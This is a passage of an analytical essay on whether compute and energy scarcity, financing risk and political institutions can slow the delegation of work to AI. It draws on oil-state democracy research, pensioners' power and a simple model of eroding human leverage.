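A company that wants to hand work to AI may be unable to get enough AI capacity. AI systems run on chips in data centres, data centres need electricity, and investors pay for both long before customers do. System dynamics calls this pattern limits to growth, in which growth uses up a resource and the resulting scarcity slows growth. For AI, the pattern gives a balancing loop with one minus sign. More delegation raises demand for chips, power and finance (+), demand makes them scarcer (+), scarcity makes AI more expensive (+), and higher prices slow delegation (−).

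People can respond to this scarcity by building more chip factories and power stations. This creates a second loop: a higher price leads to more construction (+), construction reduces scarcity after a delay (−), and less scarcity lowers the price (+). This loop is also balancing, but it weakens the brake on delegation because it holds down the price of AI. Engineers weaken the brake further when they get more work out of each chip.

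### Where computing costs more than a worker

Citadel Securities relied partly on this limit when it argued against the Citrini scenario in February 2026. It expected that automating office work would need orders of magnitude more computing than companies were using. The extra demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would stop replacing people in any task where computing cost more than labour. The firm called this a "natural economic boundary".

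For a single task, AI is on the cheap side of the boundary if

chip-hours per task × rent per chip-hour < cost of paying a person

*Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026) cites prices from the prediction market Kalshi showing that Nvidia's B200, one of its newer AI chips, rented for about $6.17 an hour in August. At that price, if a person does a task for $25, AI is cheaper once it can do the task in less than about four chip-hours. If a shortage doubled the rent, AI would have to do the task in about two chip-hours, but an improvement that halved the chip-hours needed would offset the higher rent.

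In April, Citadel Securities strategist Frank Flight (2026) wrote in *The Economics of Intelligence* that shortages of computing power and energy, rather than the abilities of the models, would limit AI. He gave the example of Uber, whose chief technology officer said that the company's AI budget was already "blown away". If the budget was meant to last the calendar year, Uber was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. This shows that Uber wanted more AI than it had budgeted for, but not that it gave any work back to people.

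The price of tokens, the fragments of text AI companies usually charge for, fell 40% between the end of June and August. Yet in July, the 1% of companies that spend the most on AI increased their AI spending per employee by 49%. If the whole price fall had come in July, those companies would have bought about 2.5 times as many tokens as in June. Flight treats this as tentative evidence of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines led England to burn more coal.

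Citadel Securities trades with investors, and an investor in AI could be reassured both by the argument that AI is too expensive to replace most workers and by the argument that it is cheap enough for sales to boom. The second argument weakens the first, because the boundary for replacing workers depends on the cost of a task, which can fall even while chip rents stay high if each chip-hour does more work.

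The figures in the August note come from other firms, which makes them more useful than the firm's own forecasts. They don't show steadily worsening scarcity. Rents for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, fell 41% from their May peak and then recovered 20% from the low, leaving them about 29% below the peak. B200 rents were slightly above their own May peak. Flight warns that these markets are young and opaque.

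### How quickly the boundary moves

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

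Suppose AI needs $100 of computing for a task that a person does for $25. If that cost falls 13-fold a year, AI becomes cheaper than the person after about six and a half months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites a separate study in which the cost of solving problems from one mathematics competition fell only 3.2-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | $100 task falls to $25 | $10,000 task falls to $25 |
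|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 6.5 months | 2.3 years |
| 5-fold | 10 months | 3.7 years |
| 3.2-fold | 14 months | 5.1 years |

So even the slowest of these rates would move the boundary past an extremely expensive task in about five years. But the pace may not last. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

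Benchmark questions are also cheaper to finish than real work. One reader of the article pointed out that a company pays for failed attempts, software around the model and somebody to approve the result. If the task in the example also needed $20 of human review, the computing cost would have to fall to $5 before AI saved money. At a 13-fold fall each year, that would take 14 months. The total would never fall below $20, however cheap computing became.

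Anthropic's accounts suggest that investor subsidies explain little of the fall in prices, contrary to another reader's objection. Fortune reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Charging about 3% more would have covered the loss if customers had bought as much. Some other AI companies may subsidise their customers more heavily.

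People sometimes keep their jobs because AI models don't do the work well enough, rather than because the models cost too much. In November, Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Cheaper computing wouldn't have shifted those tasks to AI unless it had also improved the results.

### Longer tasks and rising demand

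A given task can get cheaper for AI to do while companies give it harder tasks that cost more. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Flight argues that computing needs grow with the square of a task's complexity. An AI agent repeatedly rereads its instructions, earlier steps and tool results. If a job becomes twice as long, the agent takes twice as many steps and reads twice as much on average at each one, so it reads four times as much in total.

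Suppose an AI agent needs $25 of computing to do an hour-long job that a person also does for $25. A ten-hour job costs $250 in wages. If computing needs grow with the square of the job's length, the agent needs $2,500 of computing for it, so the person keeps the job. If computing costs fall 13-fold over the next year, the agent needs only $192 and becomes cheaper than the person. If they fall 5-fold instead, the agent still needs $500, and the person stays cheaper for about five more months at that rate.

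METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Longer tasks could therefore offset most of the fall in costs, and the most ambitious uses of AI might stay close to the boundary for years, but shorter tasks would keep getting cheaper. An agent can also summarise its earlier work instead of rereading all of it, so the assumption that cost grows with the square of task length is pessimistic for many jobs.

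Rising demand could slow the fall in costs for everyone. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how Anthropic had already made its subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million.

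That last example shows a weakness in the brake. If computing power is scarce, AI companies can cut back on entertainment and keep selling to businesses, which usually pay more. Scarcity might then reduce the number of AI videos but not the amount of work people hand over to AI.

Scarce computing power may also concentrate AI in fewer companies. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) discusses this prospect with the chip analyst Dylan Patel. Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid other companies for chips because they can earn more from each one. According to the data in *Elastic Expectations*, the top 1% of spenders among AI's business customers pay $6,542 more per employee per month than in October 2023, while the median company pays $9.63 more. A high price for AI may keep a small firm's bookkeeper in work without much affecting the companies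 that automate most.

### Chips and power

According to Huxiu's *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, electricity for data centres was the main limit in 2024 and 2025, and chip production became the main limit in 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, faced demand for about three times the capacity of its most advanced production lines. Customers had reserved all of its newest line until 2028.

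A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Chipmakers also hesitate to build, because they have lost heavily in the past by expanding just before demand fell. TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT was already out. High prices therefore lead to new supply only after a long delay, during which a shortage of chips can slow the loop.

Memory is scarce too. A gigabyte of the high-speed memory in AI chips uses three to four times as much silicon as ordinary memory, and the manufacturer SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last until 2030. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reports that shortages of memory and of chip packaging, the step that joins the parts together, were affecting businesses' access to chips and what they paid for cloud computing.

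Even so, supply has grown very quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. One reason is that each chip does more. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of AI chips Broadcom shipped for Google rose about 65%, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI. Raw computing power also doesn't capture all of the improvement. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li (2026) used a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

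A shortage of electricity is more likely to delay data centres than to make computing much more expensive. Suppose a B200 chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws two kilowatts, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip then uses 20 cents of electricity an hour, or about 3% of its $6.17 hourly rent. If the price of electricity rose tenfold, the chip would cost only about 29% more to run. But a data centre that can't get a grid connection can't operate, however much it would pay for electricity. Local votes and moratoriums against data centres also cause delays.

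There is little good public data on how many projects are waiting for power. Counts of planned projects are a poor substitute, because a developer may apply for connections in several places and build in one. In February, Citadel Securities counted about 2,800 data centres planned in the United States, but Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, warns that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment. The shortage could also get worse in ways that current forecasts miss. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, written by an energy engineer, points out that most forecasts start from planned chips and data centres. It tries to start instead from the amount of useful work that people might want from AI, and presents the result as a first exploration rather than a forecast.

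### A ceiling or a delay

A one-time shortage mostly just delays growth. If the capacity to run AI agents grows 4.6-fold a year, a disaster that destroyed half of it would set it back by about five and a half months. A lasting fall in the growth rate would matter more. If capacity only doubled each year, a tenfold increase would take 3.3 years instead of 1.5. The increase would still happen, but a legislature that needed two years to pass a law could pass it before then.

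Scarcity would set a ceiling only if it stopped the cost of doing a task with AI from falling while AI was still more expensive than the worker. That could happen for some tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that models below a certain size are probably too small to have certain abilities. If so, developers can't keep shrinking a model to save money, and each ability has a minimum cost on a given kind of chip. If a worker does a task for $25, a minimum of $30 would protect them, at least until chips improved, but a minimum of $1 would not.

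The supply of computing power shows no sign of such a ceiling so far. Its growth has slowed since a surge in 2023, but *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has still grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Together, the evidence on costs and chips suggests that physical scarcity is delaying delegation, especially of long tasks and at smaller companies. Growth can't continue at this speed forever because energy and money are finite, but companies could hand over most office work to AI long before reaching either limit.

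### Borrowed money

Chips and power stations take years to pay for themselves, so the growth in supply depends on lenders and shareholders. The sums are now large enough to worry regulators. Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the biggest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In its November warning, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular, for example, when a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. If the AI company then earns less from customers than expected, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its sales.

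In its third-quarter filing, Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing, which is direct evidence that the shortage of computing power was costing AI companies money. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the quarter, or almost 60% of revenue.

The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments. Anthropic's revenue would take 13 years to add up to that much if it stayed at $17 billion a quarter, or less than two years if it kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter. The company can therefore meet its commitments only if people keep buying much more AI, and growth had already slowed from 144% the quarter before. Its suppliers are relying on those commitments as they build.

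This loop is balancing, and it could act abruptly. Rapid delegation encourages borrowing (+), which increases the revenue that AI companies need (+). Needing more revenue makes a shortfall more likely (+), and a shortfall cuts off investment (−). But until a shortfall comes, the borrowed money speeds up delegation.

### Two kinds of financial crash

If lenders lost confidence before builders finished the data centres, many of them would never open. AI companies would have less computing power for training and customers, and the shortage would last longer. In the earlier reconstruction of AI's reach and its limits, this would lower the growth rate *a*. Such a crash would also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the St. Louis Fed, one of America's regional central banks, that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of American economic growth in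 the first three quarters of 2025.

A crash after the data centres opened could have the opposite effect. Suppose an owner needs to charge $6 per chip-hour, of which $5 repays the cost of construction and $1 covers running costs. The owner goes bankrupt, and a buyer takes over the data centre for 40% of what it cost to build. The buyer needs only $2 to repay the investment, so it can charge $3. The original investors lose much of their money, but at that price companies using AI can rent twice as much computing for the same money. Hunchfox (2026) expects roughly this outcome in *The Cost of Abundance*, a forecast in a little-known newsletter. The forecast describes a credit crunch in which some data centres sell for far less than they cost to build, while AI keeps running.

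Both could happen in the same crisis. Existing data centres would become cheaper at once, and the lack of new ones would start to matter a few years later as the old chips aged. A recession might also push companies to cut staff just as AI got cheaper, as in the Citrini scenario. The amount of money at stake is also uncertain. Hunchfox expects about $3.8 trillion of AI investment from 2023 to 2030, while Dwarkesh Patel's introduction to his interview gives a total of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade.

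An early crash would therefore do more to slow delegation than a late one. It would still be a poor substitute for a deliberate slowdown, because nobody controls when a crash comes, and investment could resume once investors forgot their losses.

### Signs of a binding limit

Chip rents rise when companies delegate more, so high rents don't prove that scarcity is stopping delegation. Comparing several measures over time would give better evidence.

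| Measure | Sign of a binding limit | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of finished work, relative to wages | stops falling for a year or more | benchmark costs falling about 13-fold a year; little data on real work |
| Token prices and chip rents | both keep rising | in summer, tokens fell 40% while rents recovered |
| Price of renting chips for three years | higher than renting them today | in July, renting an H100 immediately cost about 13% more |
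| Data centres that have power | growth falls well short of demand for years | poor public data |
| Tasks returned to people because of computing costs | common, and lasting | poor public data |

The third measure shows what traders expect. If they thought scarcity would get worse, they would pay extra to secure chips for later years. In July they paid less, though probably in part because today's chips will be out of date by then.

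The last measure would be the most convincing, but researchers would have to follow individual tasks to collect it. A company that finds its AI bill too high can switch to a cheaper model, limit how often staff use it, or wait a few months for prices to fall. Computing costs would have set a lasting boundary only if the company hired people for the work and kept them after prices next fell.

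## Which counter-forces survive the loss of human leverage?

The pessimists' claim that counter-forces fail along with human leverage could be right about some forces and wrong about others. A strike slows the spread of AI only while employers need the strikers, but a chip shortage slows it whether or not people have leverage.

### What each force draws on

Suppose AI could do almost all paid work more cheaply than people, while elections and laws stayed as they are now.

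| Counter-force | What it draws on | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and union contracts | labour | very little once contracts expired |
| Demand for human work | spending | whatever owners of capital and people on state payments chose to buy |
| Political backlash | votes | votes, as long as those who run the state obey the winners |
| Regulation | votes and officials' expertise | existing rules, if anyone could still enforce them |
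| Liability | courts | mostly claims by companies and wealthy people |
| AI failures | companies' own losses | the losses, but fewer people able to take over |
| Falling wages | employers' wish to save money | jobs where people accept less than AI costs |
| Energy and chips | physical scarcity | all of it |
| Capital | investors' fear of losses | all of it |

Liability would probably outlast strikes because companies need courts too. A firm that buys faulty parts from an automated factory wants compensation, even if neither business employs anyone. But courts could work well for companies and still neglect small claims like the one against Air Canada. A legislature could also shield approved AI systems from claims by the public while leaving business contracts alone.

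Falling wages are an unusual counter-force because they slow automation most when workers are least able to refuse a pay cut. They would stop protecting jobs once AI cost less than a person needs to live on.

Physical scarcity doesn't depend on people, but it can make them compete with AI for the same energy. In the earlier chip example, a tenfold rise in the price of electricity made computing only about 29% more expensive. The same increase would raise the monthly bill of a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours from $90 to $900. In an open market, the household would have to cut back long before the data centre did.

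Governments can prevent this by reserving power for homes or restricting data centres, as many American voters chose to do in November. These rules depend on votes, so scarcity could keep limiting AI after people lost their leverage but might no longer protect them.

### Countries that live on oil

It is hard to judge how long votes would continue to influence governments, because no country has yet automated most of its work. The closest comparison is a country whose government is funded by oil and needs little money from its people.

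Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, and this was true outside the Middle East as well. Other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities didn't. Ross tested three explanations:

- Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of it.
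- It pays for stronger security forces.
- Growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

The contrast between minerals and crops fits the argument about leverage, because mining needs far fewer workers than farming. But governments can also collect income from minerals more easily than from crops, so the contrast can't show whether labour or control of the money matters more.

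In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no evidence that oil hinders democracy. They used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed their data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as those without it. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when the threshold for counting as an oil producer was higher.

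Andersen and Ross trace the change to the 1970s, when governments across the developing world seized their oil industries or forced better terms on foreign companies. Until then, a handful of those companies had kept most of the profits. In this account, oil began to protect rulers only when the money started going to them.

If that is right, rulers should lose some of this protection when the oil runs down. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross followed 36 countries past their peak in production. Fifteen years after the peak, these countries' scores on a democracy index had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common, and elections became more competitive. The researchers are cautious about claiming that the decline caused all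 this, and the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. Still, the findings suggest that people can regain some leverage when a government needs their taxes again. AI income wouldn't run out as oil does, so people couldn't count on the same recovery.

Other researchers are not convinced that oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O’Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) studied Guyana, where ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits in 2015 and where a government refused for five months to accept its defeat in the 2020 election. Guyana's parties had fought over election results long before the discovery, and Swenson and Schmoll blame ethnic division and a winner-take-all political system. Commercial production began only in 2019, so the case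 provides little evidence about how decades of dependence on oil affect democracy.

The best-supported claim is the narrow one that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross reached this conclusion in a 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, accept that substantial evidence supports it, though they see no consensus on whether a general curse exists. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is much weaker.

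### How far AI income resembles oil

AI, like oil, could produce a great deal of income with little labour. The history of the 1970s suggests asking who would receive that income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an automated Britain in which the lasting profits go as licence fees to the owners of AI technology, who are largely abroad. British companies can deduct those fees from their taxable profits, so in the model ordinary corporation tax collects almost nothing from the AI boom.

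Suppose a British firm earns £100 from an automated service, pays £80 to a foreign AI company and spends £15 on other things. A 25% tax on its £5 profit raises £1.25. If the firm had spent the £80 on wages, the government could have taxed the wages too.

Such a country would be more like an oil producer before the 1970s than like Saudi Arabia today. Its government would have lost the income that made it depend on workers without gaining new income to spend on police or favours, so it might be too poor to protect its people rather than rich enough not to need them. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes watching for a shift towards taxes on AI companies, but that shift might never come in such a country, even after most people's work had lost its value. Today's oil states are a better comparison for a country that is home to the leading AI companies and taxes them heavily.

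Many of the countries most involved in AI are established democracies, which seem to withstand the political effects of oil better. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, in which oil discoveries helped leaders stay in power only where democracy was weak. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* points out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialise.

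This is encouraging, but all of these democracies still needed workers. Even Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and much of that comes from workers. Such cases show that democracy can survive a partial loss of leverage, but not what would happen if almost nobody's work had any value.

A loss of leverage also doesn't determine how well people live. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Omanis benefited from their ruler's choices even though they couldn't vote him out.

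### The power of pensioners

Retired people are an obvious counterexample to the claim that power depends on labour. They do little paid work, yet politicians are often afraid to upset them. Keir Starmer's popularity as British prime minister first collapsed after he cut a winter fuel payment for pensioners, according to The Spinoff. His successor Andy Burnham's first promise was to keep the "triple lock", which raises the state pension each year at least as fast as both prices and average earnings.

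Part of the explanation is that older people vote. In New Zealand, people of retirement age were 21% of adults but 26% of the electorate in 2023. They also hold a lot of wealth. The Harvard Gazette's *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026) argues that the age of politicians matters less than the age of voters and of the wealthy. Tim Vlandas, in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, goes further, arguing that older voters have steered whole economies towards good pensions and low inflation at the expense of growth and jobs. A reply in The Political Quarterly objects that older people don't all want the same things, and that low inflation also suited many businesses. Pensioners may therefore get some of the credit for policies that had other powerful supporters.

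New Zealand's retired voters make up 26% of the electorate, so even if they all agreed, they would need the support of about a third of everyone else to win. Working people have at least two reasons to give it. Many have parents who would need their help if pensions fell, and nearly all expect to grow old.

The fear of being the next target protects people in other situations too. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, which he values at about a trillion dollars. He answers that everyone else would realise they might be next and would have less reason to work or invest. He thinks the same fear could protect property owners in an economy run by AI, because AI systems that expected newer ones to make them obsolete would have a reason not to rob those already obsolete.

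The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that those who are useful could draw a line between themselves and those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that systems that are useful today could themselves produce nothing later. This argument depends on AI systems owning property and expecting to become obsolete, and it applies less well to the human owners of AI. A 40-year-old nurse knows she will probably be a pensioner one day, but the owner of a large AI company has little reason to expect to end up unemployed and living on state payments.

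Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares living among far more capable robots to retiring in another country. A retiree doesn't need the people there to value her skills, but does need them to respect her property. Hanson argues that people living among such robots would likewise be safe if the law protecting them were also the one the robots used to settle disputes among themselves. A shared law is harder to break for one group alone, but it can contain exceptions that people without leverage might be unable to prevent.

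There is little direct evidence on whether pensioners' power rests on working relatives or on institutions. State pensions generally go to childless people on the same terms as to parents, which suggests that the law protects individuals who have no relatives to speak up for them. But this doesn't show that the law would protect pensioners as a group if no one else were working, because the clerks who pay pensions, the judges who hear appeals and the police who enforce rulings are nearly all of working age.

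If AI made most people unemployed, they would be a majority and, unlike pensioners, could win an election without allies. But also unlike pensioners, they would have no large working population beside them that the state still needed and that expected to join them. Pensioners show that one group can keep its power without working, but whether everyone could do so at once depends on whether the people and machines that run the state would keep obeying election results.

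### When resistance weakens

In the earlier model, the gap between AI's reach, K, and the limits on it, M, drives growth at rate a, and people turn it into new limits at a constant rate b. If delegation destroys leverage, b should instead fall as K rises. A simple way to add this is

b = 1 − K/C, but never less than zero

where C is the reach at which resistance vanishes. This is an illustration, since nobody has measured C, and real resistance wouldn't fall in a straight line. As before, a is 0.5 a year, K starts at 1 and M starts at 0.

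| Reach at which resistance vanishes (C) | Where K settles |
|---|---|
| never vanishes | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.55 |
| 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | never |

Limits narrow the gap with AI only while b is larger than a, which here means while K is below half of C. If the gap closes before K reaches that point, the limits hold. This happens with C at 10, where K settles near 2.55, well below 5. With C at 7, the gap is still open when K reaches 3.5, so the gap starts to grow again.

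That failure would look like success for a long time. With C at 7, the gap between K and M shrinks from 1 to 0.16 in ten years and to about 0.11 in twenty. By then, AI's reach is growing by only about 1.5% a year, and a government could reasonably claim to have the problem under control. But by year 30 the gap has widened again to 0.16. In year 41, K reaches 7, resistance disappears, and the gap starts doubling every 17 months.

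As in the earlier model, the two cases would be hard to tell apart from early measurements of K. After three years, K is 1.91 if C is 10 and 1.98 if C is 7. Measuring b directly would be more useful, because early success may not last if b is falling. One way to do this is to check whether similar harms still lead to equally strong rules as AI takes over more work.

The timing of a response also matters. In year 20, removing 3% of AI's reach would close the gap, and it would stay closed because b would still be slightly larger than a. In year 41, closing the gap would require removing 27%, and even then any small new gap would grow.

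### Fixing leverage in place early

People who expect their leverage to shrink could use it now to create rights and institutions that would still work later. In the model, this would put a floor under b. The next table shows the results with C at 7 and the floor in place from the start.

| Lowest value b can take | Where K settles | If the floor is later removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | |
| 0.4 | never, but growth is slower | growth speeds up |
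| 0.6 | 3.7 | any remaining gap reopens |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | K stays near 2.6 |

A weak guarantee only delays disempowerment. The main objection to early action is that a later government can repeal any law, but the last two rows show, more surprisingly, that the effect of repeal depends on the floor. With a floor of 0.6, people depend on the law permanently, because K has passed the level at which they could hold it back by themselves. With a floor of 0.8, the law keeps K low enough that people could still resist if they lost the law. A guarantee is therefore safer if it preserves people's leverage than if it only compensates them for losing it.

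Public ownership is one form such a guarantee could take. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. At a 5% return, it would pay each person about $15,000 a year, less than half of what Davidson's proposed fund would pay. A government could build a similar fund by taking shares in AI companies or taxing their earnings. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use, and argues that governments must pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

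*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that a tax on robots would miss most of the profit, because the profit goes to the owners of the AI, not the owners of the machines. It recommends a levy on AI revenue instead. In the earlier British example, a 5% levy on the £80 licence fee would raise £4, more than three times as much as corporation tax. More competition among AI companies would also shrink their profits, but it would leave no money for a fund.

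A fund gives people income, but it gives them leverage only if they control it. If ministers manage the shares and decide on the payments, citizens are in much the same position as people on benefits. They would have more control if they held the shares themselves and could vote them. Assadi's argument about Alaska is a reason to make these shares legally identical to everyone else's. A government could cancel a special class of "citizen shares" without alarming other investors, but seizing ordinary shares would make every shareholder fear losing their own.

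A standing regulator with inspectors and the power to halt dangerous uses of AI could also preserve leverage, because people wouldn't need to win a new vote in the legislature after every incident. That would shorten the delays that let AI's reach grow. The regulator would need its own income and staff who could assess AI systems without relying on them, or it might lose the ability to use its legal powers. The industry could also capture it, and a single powerful agency might be easier to capture than a legislature.

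Guyana gives a reason to doubt that any of these institutions would work alone. Swenson and Schmoll suggest that sovereign wealth funds and similar safeguards may result from politicians' existing desire to spend wisely rather than cause it. They also warn that a government that saves too much of its oil money while voters want help now may lose to a rival with less respect for democracy.

A law would be harder to repeal if it had active defenders. A fund that began paying small dividends within a year would have millions of recipients who would notice if the payments stopped, much as pensioners notice a cut in their fuel allowance. A fund that promised large payments in 2045 would have few defenders until then. But paying dividends now leaves less to invest, so a legislature would have to give up some future income for a better chance that the fund survives.
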